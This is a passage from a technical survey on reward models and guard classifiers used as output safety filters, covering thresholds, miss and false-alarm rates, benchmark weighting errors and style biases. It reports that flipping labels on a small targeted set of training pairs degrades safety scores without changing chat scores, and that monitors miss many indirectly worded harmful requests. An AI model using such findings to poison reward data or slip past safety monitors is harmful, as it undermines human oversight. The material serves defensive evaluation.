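The experiments are more worrying for the cost model than the theory is. Pandit and colleagues had the *Safe RLHF* generator answer 1,000 prompts, and human experts checked the responses that either the *Safe RLHF* cost model or the team's own cost model classified as safe. The *Safe RLHF* model classified only 94 responses as safe, and the experts agreed on 86 of them. The team's model classified 786 as safe, and the experts agreed on 714, so the *Safe RLHF* model must have blocked at least 628 safe responses. In one example, it flagged the advice to "call a locksmith or wait", and in another it flagged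 a refusal that described social engineering as dangerous and unethical. Pandit and colleagues conclude that it reacts to alarming words more than to meaning.

The size of the gap may be misleading, partly because the prompts came from the team's own collection, which also supplied the 2,500 labelled responses used to train its model. On XSTest, a public set of 450 prompts that includes many harmless ones with alarming words, the *Safe RLHF* cost model scored 7% on one set of responses and 32% on another. Both scores are below what random guessing would get on a yes-or-no question, and far below the 84% to 96% in its developers' tests. A wrong cutoff or chat format could produce such scores, so both are worth ruling out before attributing the scores to the training method.

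Pandit and colleagues propose a guard classifier, trained on labels alone, as the replacement. It let through many more safe responses than the *Safe RLHF* model, but it also let through 72 of the 1,000 unsafe ones, compared with 8. A different threshold would produce a similar trade-off, and the published counts don't show how the two models would compare if they missed the same number of unsafe responses.

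### Learning how strict a policy is

A fixed zero point fits only one safety policy. A game developer may allow fights and blood but forbid severed limbs, while a children's site forbids all three. *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* describes an 8-billion-parameter model, the Configurable Safety Reward Model (CSRM), that takes the policy as input along with the conversation. Its score is the logarithm of the odds that its next word is "safe" rather than "unsafe", so a score of zero means the two words are equally likely.

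The training pairs are unusual. Both members of a pair contain the same response, but one comes with a stricter policy. To build them, the researchers did the following for each category of harm:

1. A language model listed kinds of violation within the category and ordered them by severity.
2. It wrote a series of guidelines. The most lenient forbade only the worst kind of violation, and each stricter one forbade more.
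3. A classifier applied the guidelines to real conversations. The researchers kept a pair of guidelines only if they could be confident that the stricter one flagged more than 95% of what the lenient one flagged. Without a single exception, that takes at least 59 flagged conversations.

The model then learned to give the response a higher score under the lenient guideline:

$$\ell = -\log\sigma\big(r_{\text{lenient}} - r_{\text{strict}}\big)$$

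The published formula swaps the two scores, which must be a mistake, because the trained model behaves as described here. Training combined this loss with an ordinary classification loss on safe/unsafe labels. The researchers also invented extra policy categories for each conversation, only some of which made the response unsafe.

The table shows results on BeaverTails and CoSApien, a set of 200 prompts with unusual policies. F1 combines the share of unsafe responses that a model flags with the share of its flags that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. Calibration error measures how far predicted probabilities are from observed frequencies.

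| Model | BeaverTails F1 | Calibration error | CoSApien F1 | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.839 | 0.119 | 0.840 | 0.169 |
| CSRM without strictness pairs or extra categories | 0.898 | 0.056 | 0.824 | 0.141 |
| CSRM with strictness pairs only | 0.910 | 0.049 | 0.815 | 0.123 |
| Full CSRM | 0.911 | 0.017 | 0.946 | 0.076 |

The strictness pairs mainly improved ranking. They raised accuracy on human preference pairs from the *Safe RLHF* data from 66.1% to 76.6%. The paper also attributes most of the improvement in calibration to them, but the extra categories improved it more on both datasets in the table.

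Changing the written policy doesn't fully override what the model learned in training. Under a strict policy, CSRM flagged 84% of responses that violated a given category. Deleting the category from the policy lowered the rate only to 72%, while explicitly permitting the content lowered it to about 14%. A developer who wants to allow a type of content should explicitly permit it in the policy rather than just delete the category.

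Policies that contradict themselves are riskier. When a policy both forbade and permitted violence, the model flagged 32% of violent responses, compared with 95% when the policy only forbade it. For privacy violations, the share flagged fell from 96% to 9%. A long policy written by several people can easily contain such a conflict, and the filter would give no warning of it.

The method also works with a smaller model, built on Qwen3 with about 2 billion parameters, which had an F1 of 0.830 on BeaverTails and 0.890 on CoSApien. Requiring the lenient score to exceed the strict one by a full point cut the CoSApien F1 to 0.757. The guidelines establish only which policy is stricter, not by how much, so a fixed margin forces the model to learn a gap that isn't in the data.

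### Best-of-N needs a way to say no

In the opening example, best-of-N would choose the safe response both times, but it can't choose a safe response if all $N$ are unsafe. If each response to a prompt is unsafe with probability $p$, independently of the others, this happens with probability $p^N$.

| Chance that one response is unsafe | All 4 unsafe | All 16 unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.2% | almost never |
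| 50% | 6% | 0.002% |
| 95% | 81% | 44% |
| 99% | 96% | 85% |

These figures assume a perfect reward model, so they are the lowest miss rates that best-of-N alone can achieve. When 95% of responses are unsafe, best-of-N would need 90 responses to bring the miss rate below 1%.

The average rate of unsafe responses can be very misleading here. Suppose a generator's responses are unsafe 95% of the time on a fifth of the prompts and 1.25% of the time on the rest, for an overall rate of 20%. With best-of-4, all four responses would be unsafe for 16% of prompts, about a hundred times as often as the first row of the table suggests. A developer should estimate $p$ separately for each prompt, by generating perhaps 20 responses to each of a few hundred prompts.

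Best-of-N therefore needs a threshold or a fallback. The easiest fallback is to add a stock refusal as one more candidate. The user then sees a generated response only if it scores higher than the refusal, which is equivalent to subtracting the refusal's score from the response's score and using a threshold of zero. Both methods have the same weakness on harmless prompts, where an unsafe answer may score above a refusal.

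Pandit and colleagues use a reward model for helpfulness, $r$, and a cost model, $c$, together. With a cost limit $d$ and a penalty weight $\lambda$, they choose the response with the highest value of

$$r(x,y) - \lambda\max\big(0,\; c(x,y)-d\big)$$

They guarantee that the chosen response exceeds the limit by at most $\varepsilon$ if at least one candidate is within the limit and $\lambda$ is at least $R_{\max}/\varepsilon$, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest absolute value a reward can have. The proof assumes that the safe candidate's reward isn't negative, although Bradley-Terry rewards often are. Suppose $R_{\max}$ is 5, $\varepsilon$ is 0.5 and $\lambda$ is 10. A safe response with a reward of −4 then loses to one that has a reward of 5 but exceeds the limit by 0.8, because the second response's total is $5 - 10 \times 0.8 = -3$. Doubling the minimum $\lambda$ fixes the proof. Even then,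 the guarantee applies to the cost model's scores, not actual harm, and it doesn't hold when every candidate is over the limit.

A simpler rule is to discard every response whose cost is above the limit and show the most helpful of the rest, or a refusal if none remain. This gives a stronger guarantee, because no response above the limit can get through, and it requires no penalty weight.

Ji and colleagues suggested checking each answer together with its question and generating again if the answer is unsafe, instead of rejecting the question. Rho and Lee's method, best of mini-N in-loop, splits the total number of responses into small batches and saves computation by stopping as soon as one response scores above a calibrated threshold. If none does, the system can decline or pass the question to a person. In their film-review experiment, the method accepted 70% fewer unacceptable responses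 than ordinary best-of-N. A more lenient setting, meant for speed, made generation over 22% faster on average.

If the filter is perfect and the system generates one response at a time, up to a limit of four, a prompt whose responses are unsafe 20% of the time takes 1.2 responses on average. A prompt whose responses are unsafe 95% of the time takes 3.7 and usually still ends in a refusal. Most of the extra computing goes to prompts where another attempt is least likely to help, so a low limit on retries loses few safe responses.

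## Measuring misses and false alarms

Once a filter has a threshold, two numbers describe how well it works. The miss rate is the share of unsafe responses that it lets through, and the false-alarm rate is the share of safe responses that it blocks. To measure either rate, people have to label individual responses safe or unsafe. Most published scores for reward models come from comparisons between responses, which don't provide either rate.

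### What happens to 10,000 responses

Suppose a generator writes 10,000 responses and 1% of them are unsafe. A filter catches 90% of the unsafe ones and has a false-alarm rate of 5%.

| | Blocked | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Safe | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

The filter misses 10 unsafe responses and blocks 495 safe ones. Its precision, the share of its blocks that are correct, is 90 out of 585, or 15%. Precision is low because safe responses outnumber unsafe ones by 99 to 1, so even a small error rate on safe responses produces many false alarms. For half of its blocks to be correct while it still catches 90 unsafe responses, the filter would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.9%.

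Overall accuracy is not a useful measure here. The filter is right 95% of the time, but a filter that never blocked anything would be right 99% of the time.

The F1 scores that many papers report are calculated from precision and recall (the share of unsafe responses caught):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

This filter has an F1 of 0.26. On a test set where half the responses are unsafe, the same miss and false-alarm rates would give a precision of 95% and an F1 of 0.92. Test sets usually contain a much larger share of unsafe responses than real traffic does, so even if a filter has a published F1 above 0.9, most of the responses it blocks in real traffic may be safe. The miss and false-alarm rates don't change with the share of unsafe responses, as long as the responses are otherwise of the same kind.

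### Moving the threshold

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of unsafe responses caught against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold. The area under it, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen safe response scores higher than a randomly chosen unsafe one. It is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

AUROC resembles pairwise accuracy, but it also compares responses to different prompts, as a threshold does. In the earlier example with prompts A and B, pairwise accuracy was 100%, although no threshold separated the safe responses from the unsafe ones. The AUROC was 0.75 because the safe response to prompt A scored below the unsafe response to prompt B.

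A simple calculation shows how large the difference can be. Suppose that scores follow bell curves, that the random noise on each response has a standard deviation of 1 point, and that safe responses score 2.33 points higher than unsafe ones on average. The safe response then scores higher in 95% of comparisons within a prompt. Only the spread of the prompt offsets varies across the table.

| Spread of prompt offsets | Pairwise accuracy | AUROC | Miss rate at 5% false alarms |
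|---|---|---|---|
| none | 95% | 0.95 | 25% |
| 1 point | 95% | 0.88 | 50% |
| 2 points | 95% | 0.77 | 73% |

Pairwise accuracy is the same in all three rows, while the miss rate nearly triples. Even with no offsets, the filter misses a quarter of unsafe responses. To match the filter in the 10,000-response example, this one would need a pairwise accuracy of about 98% and no offsets.

AUROC has a weakness too, since it covers thresholds that nobody would use. Operators who can accept a false-alarm rate of 1% need to know the miss rate at that point on the curve, and two filters with the same AUROC can differ a lot there.

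*Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) uses the term "operating point" for the false-alarm rate and the share of harmful cases caught at a fixed threshold. It studies probes, small classifiers that read a language model's hidden states, after an update to that model. It counts a probe as damaged if its false-alarm rate at least doubles or falls to half or less. A lower false-alarm rate usually means that the probe also catches fewer harmful cases. AUROC can stay the same despite these changes because it doesn't involve a threshold.

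Calibration is a separate property. A filter's probabilities are calibrated if about 10% of the responses that it rates 10% likely to be unsafe really are unsafe. Bradley-Terry scores need an added calibration layer to become probabilities, and that layer depends on how common unsafe responses were in the data used to fit it. If unsafe responses made up a share $\pi_1$ of that data and make up $\pi_2$ of real traffic, the odds need a correction:

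$$\text{odds}_{\text{traffic}} = \text{odds}_{\text{test}} \times \frac{\pi_2/(1-\pi_2)}{\pi_1/(1-\pi_1)}$$

Suppose half of the responses in the fitting data were unsafe, but only 1% of those in traffic are. A response rated 50% likely to be unsafe then has only a 1% chance of being unsafe. A developer who blocked everything rated above 9% without correcting for this difference would block responses whose chance of being unsafe is as low as about 0.1%.

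### What a small test can prove

If a filter's true miss rate is $m$, it catches all of $n$ unsafe responses with probability $(1-m)^n$. A test with no misses therefore rules out, at 95% confidence, any miss rate above

$$m_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

If a filter catches all 50 unsafe responses in a test, the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit on its miss rate is 5.8%. A filter that misses one unsafe response in 17 would still catch all 50 about one time in 20.

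| Unsafe responses tested | Misses | Highest plausible miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 5.8% |
| 50 | 1 | 9.1% |
| 100 | 0 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.3% |

These limits assume that the cases are independent. Three hundred responses to 30 prompts provide less evidence than 300 responses to 300 prompts, because a filter that misses one unsafe response to a prompt will often miss other unsafe responses to it.

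The main difficulty in measuring misses is collecting enough unsafe responses. If 1% of traffic is unsafe, a developer would have to label about 30,000 random responses to find 300. Labeling only the responses the filter allowed is even slower. In the 10,000-response example, 10 of the 9,415 allowed responses are unsafe, so a random sample of 1,000 allowed responses would contain about one. Developers usually use prompts chosen to draw out unsafe responses instead, but the resulting miss rate applies to those prompts and not to ordinary traffic. False alarms are much easier to measure. A thousand random responses are enough to estimate a false-alarm rate of 5% to within about 1.4 percentage points.

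The limits also hold only for inputs like the ones tested. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) studied AI agent guardrails that measure how similar two texts are. One threshold gave no false alarms in 192 harmless cases for either of two models, which would normally rule out a rate above 1.5%. With new request templates and source formats, the same threshold flagged 7.8% of one model's harmless replies and 35.9% of the other's. This strict threshold also cut the first model's detections from 11 of 19 to 1 of 19.

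A threshold can fail in the same way when it is moved to another dataset. In *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026), thresholds set for 5% false alarms on one dataset produced false alarm rates as high as 79% on another. Resetting the threshold using only labelled harmless examples from the new dataset met the study's target in every configuration. Such examples are easier to collect than unsafe ones.

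### Do RewardBench and RewardBench 2 penalise needless refusals?

RewardBench measures false alarms to some extent, through its 250 over-refusal pairs. The prompts come from XSTest, and the rejected response is always a full or partial refusal. When none of the models used to generate responses refused a prompt, Lambert and colleagues added a stock refusal. A reward model that always preferred the more cautious response would still be right on 66% of the safety pairs.

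The results for each part of the benchmark show why the average should be interpreted carefully. The second and last columns of this table combine the published results for each part.

| Model | Right when caution is correct (490 pairs) | Right when answering is correct (250 pairs) | Published safety average | Average counting each pair once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM 8B | 92.2 | 87.2 | 92.2 | 90.5 |
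| Starling-RM 34B | 84.7 | 93.6 | 88.2 | 87.7 |
| StableLM 2 12B Chat | 89.0 | 56.8 | 82.6 | 78.1 |
| Qwen1.5 14B Chat | 86.3 | 41.6 | 76.3 | 71.2 |
| UltraRM 13B | 39.2 | 94.8 | 54.3 | 58.0 |

Starling and Qwen do about equally well on dangerous prompts. On harmless ones, Qwen prefers the refusal more than half the time, and Starling 6% of the time. StableLM prefers the refusal for 43% of the harmless prompts, despite a respectable published average of 82.6. Those prompts are meant to be tricky, so these rates would be lower for ordinary traffic.

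The published averages probably swap two weights. They match the separate results only if the 250 pairs that deserve an answer are weighted as 154 and the 154 XSTest pairs that deserve a refusal are weighted as 250. This holds for all eight models that Lambert and colleagues list in their comparison of safety behaviour. With the swapped weights, a model that always preferred the cautious response would score 79%, not 66%. Later studies that used the same scoring code would have the same problem, and comparing their safety scores with 66% would make the models look better than they are. A developer can avoid this by reading the result for the 250 harmless prompts separately.

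RewardBench 2 doesn't penalise needless refusals, because the correct response in its safety section is always the one that declines. Malik and colleagues nevertheless describe the section as a test of whether models correctly comply or refuse. The prompts come from CoCoNot, a dataset of requests that a model should decline fully or partly. The researchers dropped contested categories, such as questions about subjective matters, and checked every item by hand, so the labels are probably accurate.

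Most recent models correctly declined the unsafe requests in RewardBench 2, so the researchers added deliberately unsafe models and used system prompts to get other models to comply, according to the paper's appendix. Some rejected responses may therefore be easy to recognise from their style. A filter for a modern generator, however, has to find the rarer, subtler failures of a model that usually behaves well.

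### How far benchmark gains carry over

RewardBench 2 scores had a 0.87 correlation with best-of-16 performance on seven tasks in subjects such as mathematics and coding, so the correlation isn't evidence about safety. Two parts of the benchmark, Focus and Ties, had weaker correlations with those tasks, which Malik and colleagues attribute to the tasks not using the skills these parts test. By the same reasoning, the experiment can't validate the safety part.

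The choice of generator matters too. The researchers tried stronger generators, but too many of their 16 responses were correct, which left little for a reward model to choose between, so they used a weaker one whose responses varied more. A safety filter has the same problem when it is used with a generator that rarely produces unsafe responses, because nearly all the responses are acceptable and the filter's performance depends on the few bad ones.

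Gains on one benchmark may not appear on another. Liu and colleagues at Skywork AI found that reward models with higher RewardBench scores often did little better on other tests. Safety scores can also differ sharply between benchmarks. The team's earlier 27-billion-parameter model had excellent safety scores on RewardBench 2 and poor ones on RMB. Malik and colleagues found that the two versions of RewardBench agreed less well on outside developers' models than on models the researchers had trained themselves, which may mean that some developers had tuned their models to the first version.

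Benchmark scores can help rule out weak models, but they can't show whether a filter with a given threshold will miss 2% of unsafe responses or 20%.

### Reward models and guard classifiers on the same responses

No published study seems to have tested a plain Bradley-Terry reward model against a guard classifier of similar size on the same labelled responses. Pandit and colleagues compared the *Safe RLHF* cost model with their own classifier, but a cost model also learns from safety labels, and they tested each model at only one threshold.

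The closest recent comparison is in *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment*. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model, CSRM, on safety labels and preference pairs together. They tested it against Llama Guard 3, Google's guard model ShieldGemma, and the instruct checkpoint they had started from.

| Test | Llama Guard 3 8B | ShieldGemma 9B | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | CSRM 8B |
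|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm detection, BeaverTails (F1) | 0.839 | 0.803 | 0.762 | 0.911 |
| Harm detection, WildGuardMix (F1) | 0.950 | 0.951 | 0.912 | 0.953 |
| Over-refusal, XSTest (F1) | 0.836 | 0.831 | 0.905 | 0.941 |
| Over-refusal, OR-Bench (F1) | 0.784 | 0.644 | 0.630 | 0.831 |
| Pairwise accuracy, *Safe RLHF* pairs | 59.4% | 59.0% | 64.2% | 76.3% |

CSRM did best in every row, but its training data included BeaverTails and WildGuardMix, which gave it an advantage in the first two rows. Even so, the three specialised models are practically tied on WildGuardMix. The over-refusal tests contain only prompts, so the researchers created each response by writing "Sure." followed by the prompt. This shows how a model reacts to alarming words but not how it would classify a real answer. An F1 score combines misses and false alarms, so these figures don't give a false-alarm rate.

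The last row is the most useful for judging preference training. Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma pick the safer response in only 59% of pairs, not far above guessing, yet both reach an F1 of 0.95 on WildGuardMix. The strictness pairs raised CSRM's pairwise accuracy by about 10 points but its F1 on BeaverTails by only 0.012. A model can therefore rank pairs poorly and still detect harm well, and a large improvement in ranking may hardly change detection. This is probably partly because many pairs contain two safe or two unsafe responses, which a filter doesn't need to tell apart.

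Comparing F1 scores can also be unfair when each model uses its default cutoff. On the unusual policies of CoSApien, the instruct checkpoint was better than ShieldGemma at ranking unsafe responses above safe ones. Its area under the precision-recall curve, another measure that covers all cutoffs, was 0.973, compared with 0.925 for ShieldGemma. But its F1 was lower, at 0.814 compared with 0.869, because it flagged too many safe responses. Moving the cutoff would probably have reversed the F1 order.

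Guard classifiers can be much smaller than these. *GLiGuard* (2026) describes one with about 300 million parameters. Its F1 for harmful responses is 0.910 on HarmBench (a set of harmful requests), 0.845 on *Safe RLHF* data, 0.811 on BeaverTails and 0.743 on XSTest. The BeaverTails figure is only slightly below Llama Guard 3's in the table, although the two studies may not have used the same responses or the same version of F1.

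*GLiGuard* also reports a small trade-off between misses and false alarms. The HarmBench score rose by 2.1 points when the model blocked any response that either its safety output or a harm-category output flagged. The other three scores fell by 0.4 to 0.9 points because of false alarms, and the average didn't change.

The closest reward model in size is Pan's 400-million-parameter safety specialist, which ranked 89.3% of RewardBench's safety pairs correctly. There's no way to convert that figure into an F1 score, so the published results don't show which of the two would be the better filter. A direct test would be cheap:

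1. Have people label 1,000 of the generator's responses, half of them safe and half unsafe, and split them into two equal sets with different prompts.
2. Score every response with both models.
3. Use the safe responses in the first set to give each model the threshold that blocks 5% of them.
4. Compare misses and false alarms on the second set.

With 250 unsafe responses in the second set, a miss rate of 10% would have a margin of error of about 4 points, which is small enough to reveal a large difference.

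### One threshold on easy and hard prompts

*Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (Cognetti and Krishnamachari, 2026) tests how a single threshold behaves on different kinds of harmful prompts. Jev is a model that returns a probability in answer to a question the developer writes. Here it mostly judged prompts before they reached a generator with 1.5 billion parameters, so the study doesn't test a reward model, but the threshold works the same way.

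The researchers used 520 openly harmful prompts from AdvBench, 200 less obvious unsafe prompts from XSTest and 250 safe prompts from XSTest. Jev's average harm scores for the three groups were 0.98, 0.87 and 0.14. Higher scores indicate more harm, so raising the threshold blocks fewer prompts.

| Threshold | AdvBench prompts answered | Unsafe XSTest prompts answered | Safe XSTest prompts refused |
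|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 67.1% | 89.0% | 1.2% |
| 0.50 | 0.4% | 7.5% | 10.8% |
| 0.765 | 0.8% | 14.5% | 4.0% |

Both thresholds look almost perfect on AdvBench, but moving from 0.50 to 0.765 nearly doubles the number of harder prompts answered, from 15 to 29. A developer who tested only on AdvBench would choose the higher threshold because it refuses fewer safe prompts, and would not notice this increase.

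Combining the two harmful sets hides this. At 0.50, the system answered 2.4% of all harmful prompts, but that figure is low mainly because 72% of the prompts came from AdvBench. With equal numbers from each set, it would be 3.9%. It's better to report a miss rate for each kind of prompt and then weight the rates by how often the service is likely to receive each kind.

These figures count all answers, including safe ones. One of the researchers read 40 answers that the unfiltered generator had given to harmful prompts and found that 34 contained harmful content and 6 were safe. The measures in *RISA* (Chang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) have a similar limit. *RISA* defines the correct-refusal rate as the share of harmful prompts that end in a refusal, so a safe reply that isn't a refusal counts as a failure. For a response filter, people need to label the response itself.

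Cognetti and Krishnamachari also tried a system closer to a response filter. It blocked prompts with scores of at least 0.90, allowed those below 0.30, and had Jev check the responses to the rest without showing it the prompts. This check blocked 7 harmful responses and 6 safe ones, which reduced the number of harmful prompts answered from 47 to 40 and raised the number of safe prompts refused from 4 to 10.

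This more complicated system performed worse than the simple filter at the same false-alarm rate. Both refused 4.0% of safe prompts when the simple filter's threshold was 0.765, but the system answered 18.5% of the unsafe XSTest prompts and the simple filter answered 14.5%. A comparison at the original settings would not have revealed this, because the simple filter refused 10.8% of safe prompts at its original threshold of 0.50. After the researchers tuned all the system's thresholds, it did slightly better than the simple filter on the same prompts, but that advantage disappeared on held-out prompts.

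Tuning a threshold to the exact limit is also risky. The researchers used 60% of the data to choose a threshold that refused no more than 10% of safe prompts, but it refused 14% of the safe prompts in the held-back 40%. Chance could explain the difference, because the held-back data had only about 100 safe prompts, and a filter with a true rate of 10% would refuse at least 14% of them about one time in eight. Aiming for 7% or 8% when the real limit is 10% leaves some room for such errors.

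Specialised guard classifiers have the same difficulty with harmful prompts that are less obvious. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, set each guard's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts. Llama Guard 3 flagged 94% of bluntly worded harmful requests but only 15% of indirectly worded ones, and Qwen3Guard flagged 99% and 40%. Qwen3Guard's AUROC on the indirect requests was still 0.85, so a reader who saw only that figure would be unlikely to guess that it missed 60% of them at that threshold.

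The guards also caught a smaller share of the requests the generator answered than of those it refused. Catching a request the generator would have refused anyway adds no protection, so a test full of such requests makes a filter look more useful than it is. Testing a response filter on the generator's own unsafe responses avoids this problem, because every miss is a response a user would have seen.

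## How the filter fails on new inputs and under selection

A filter's measured miss and false-alarm rates apply only to responses like those it was tested on. They can get much worse when responses have a different style, when the prompts or the generator change, or when the system shows users only the highest-scoring of many responses.

### Length, formatting and the wording of refusals

The Bradley-Terry loss rewards any feature that separates chosen responses from rejected ones. If annotators tend to prefer thorough answers, a reward model can reduce its loss by scoring long answers higher, whether or not they are correct. For example, one 8-billion-parameter reward model gave a correct sentence about Schrödinger's cat a score of 4.48. It gave the same sentence with one wrong word a score of 4.47, and a longer version with the same mistake a score of 4.66.

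The example comes from an academic team, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *RM-Bench*. Their benchmark has more than 1,300 prompts on chat, code, mathematics and safety, each with a chosen and a rejected response. Every response comes in three styles: a short summary, a long plain text, and a long text with headings, bold type and other formatting. This gives nine comparisons per prompt, three at each level of difficulty:

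- **Easy:** the chosen response is longer or more formatted than the rejected one.
- **Normal:** both have the same style.
- **Hard:** the rejected response is longer or more formatted.

A model that judged only style would score 100% on the easy comparisons and 0% on the hard ones. The table combines results from the academic team and from Liu and colleagues at Skywork AI.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
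|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 0.6B | 90.3 | 78.0 | 54.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 1.7B | 93.0 | 83.4 | 59.7 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 4B | 92.1 | 84.7 | 67.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 8B | 91.9 | 85.7 | 70.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3.2 1B | 91.3 | 79.9 | 57.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3.2 3B | 91.5 | 84.1 | 67.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 |
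| First Skywork-Reward, Llama 3.1 8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 |
| INF-ORM, Llama 3.1 70B | 92.1 | 80.0 | 54.0 |

The smallest model scores 35.5 points lower on the hard comparisons than on the easy ones, and the best model scores 10.5 points lower. Larger models do better within each V2 family, but INF-ORM, with 70 billion parameters, does no better on hard comparisons than the V2 model with 0.6 billion parameters. Better training pairs made a larger difference than size. The two Skywork models built on Llama 3.1 8B differ by 40 points on the hard comparisons.

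These scores average all four subjects, and style matters less for safety. The first Skywork-Reward model scored only 28% to 34% on hard comparisons in mathematics, code and chat. On safety, it scored 97.2% for harmful prompts, where the right choice is a refusal, and 89.6% for harmless prompts with alarming words, where the right choice is an answer. Other models were less reliable:

| Reward model | Harmful prompts: easy, normal, hard | Harmless prompts: easy, normal, hard |
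|---|---|---|
| First Skywork-Reward 8B | 98.9, 98.8, 97.2 | 96.4, 93.4, 89.6 |
| GRM Gemma 2B | 94.5, 93.8, 91.4 | 90.2, 85.1, 74.7 |
| InternLM2 7B | 99.2, 97.8, 92.3 | 94.9, 79.6, 49.0 |
| Tülu 2.5 13B, HH-RLHF pairs | 89.2, 90.1, 88.3 | 85.1, 67.3, 44.0 |
| Tülu 2.5 13B, Chatbot Arena pairs | 87.1, 45.5, 8.3 | 89.6, 76.9, 31.4 |

The two Tülu models are slightly too large to count as small, but they are useful to compare because both were trained on 60,000 pairs and differ only in where those pairs came from. The model trained on general chat preferences scored a harmful reply above a refusal 92% of the time when the harmful reply was longer or more heavily formatted. The model trained on HH-RLHF, which includes harmlessness pairs, did so 12% of the time.

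Style biases can also cause false alarms. In about half of the hard comparisons on harmless prompts, InternLM2 scored a longer or more formatted refusal above a good answer. If a filter subtracts the score of a stock refusal, a short, plain refusal is therefore the better choice for this model. Its accuracy would be close to 94.9% on harmless prompts (the easy condition) and 92.3% on harmful ones (the hard condition). With a long, formatted refusal and short answers, those figures would be close to 49.0% and 99.2%.

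The wording of refusals, such as "I can't help with that", is another surface cue. StableLM 2 12B Chat often prefers needless refusals on RM-Bench, as it did on RewardBench. Even when both responses have the same style, it scores 99.1% on harmful prompts and 38.2% on harmless ones. RM-Bench can't reveal every problem of this kind because its safety pairs always contrast a refusal with an answer. They don't include safe answers to dangerous questions, or responses that apologize and then give harmful advice.

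A developer can test for these cues by rewriting 100 safe and 100 unsafe responses in the three styles, without changing the advice. If rewriting moves many of them across the threshold, the training set needs pairs in which the worse response is longer or better formatted. Oprea and Bâra found that chosen responses in HH-RLHF were only about 3 words longer on average than rejected ones, so preferring longer responses would help a model little on that dataset.

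### Finding safety features inside a reward model

Rewriting responses shows whether a reward model relies on style, but not what it has learned about safety. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) looked for safety-related features in the hidden states of two reward models. They built the models from Llama 3.2 1B and 3B Instruct and trained them on about 102,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF and WildGuardMix.

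Their tool was a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild each hidden state from a few features. Ideally, each feature has one meaning that a person can recognise. This autoencoder had 16,384 features and used 64 at a time. The researchers then did the following:

1. They added up each feature's activity over all chosen responses ($h_i^+$) and all rejected ones ($h_i^-$). They measured the contrast as
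$$s_i = \frac{h_i^+ - h_i^-}{h_i^+ + h_i^- + C}$$
where $C$ is the average total activity of a feature and keeps rare features from getting extreme values.
2. GPT-4o rated the features with the strongest contrast from 1 to 5 for relevance to safety. The researchers kept 32 features with the top rating.
3. They scored each training pair by how much more the chosen response activated the "safe" features, and how much less it activated the "unsafe" ones.
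4. They removed the lowest-scoring pairs and trained new reward models on the rest. In a separate experiment, they reversed the labels of the highest-scoring pairs to see how much damage this would do.

The table gives scores on RewardBench.

| Change to the training pairs | Safety, 1B | Safety, 3B | Chat, 1B | Chat, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3 | 94.9 | 89.4 | 89.1 |
| Remove 4% at random | 93.0 | 94.3 | 91.1 | 92.7 |
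| Remove the 4% with the lowest SAFER scores | 94.2 | 96.5 | 90.8 | 90.9 |
| Reverse 5% at random | 92.8 | 93.9 | 84.1 | 84.6 |
| Reverse the 0.5% with the highest SAFER scores | 83.1 | 86.9 | 89.1 | 90.8 |
| Reverse the 5% with the highest SAFER scores | 71.8 | 75.1 | 91.3 | 90.5 |

Removing pairs helps slightly, with about 14 more correct pairs out of 740 for the 1B model and 12 for the 3B model. The paper also reports two different safety scores for the 3B model with 8% of pairs removed, 95.95 and 94.83, a difference more than half the size of the gain. The benefit is probably real, though, because SAFER beat both random removal and a method based on reward scores at all five removal rates and both model sizes in the main comparison.

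Reversing the labels on about 500 carefully chosen pairs lowered the safety score by 8 to 9 points, while reversing about 5,000 random pairs lowered it by at most 1 point. Chat scores stayed about the same after the targeted reversals, so a developer who looked only at chat quality would have missed the damage. Label errors therefore matter most in pairs with a clear contrast between safe and unsafe responses, and people should check those first.

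The feature names may be inaccurate. GPT-4o described the top-ranked feature as content that promotes harmful, explicit or discriminatory themes, but its contrast is positive (0.59), which by the formula means it was more active in the chosen responses. It may respond to any text that mentions such themes, including refusals that explain what is wrong with a request. RewardBench doesn't control for style, so the experiments can't show whether the 32 features track harm itself or phrases that often accompany it.

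### New languages, topics and generators

Training fits the reward model's scores to the kinds of prompts and responses in the preference pairs. On other inputs, the scores depend on how well the model generalises, and nothing in the loss keeps them on the same scale as scores for inputs like the training data.

In an experiment described in the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a reward model had 72.3% pairwise accuracy on familiar data. Translating the prompts into other languages reduced accuracy only to 70.3%, perhaps partly because the model's pretraining was multilingual. Replacing some words in the responses with random ones reduced it to 65.7%. Responses from a new generator can also differ in length and structure. According to the survey, Llama models tend to write fewer, more structured reasoning steps than Qwen models. It also reports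 drops of up to 7% on another generator's responses when a DPO-trained language model serves as the reward model.

In the same experiment, scores varied much more on unfamiliar data, which is a bigger problem for a threshold than for ranking. The following example assumes that scores follow bell curves, safe responses average 3 points and unsafe ones 0, and the developer chose a threshold of 1.36 when the spread was 1 point.

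| Spread of scores | Safe response scores higher | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 98% | 5% | 9% |
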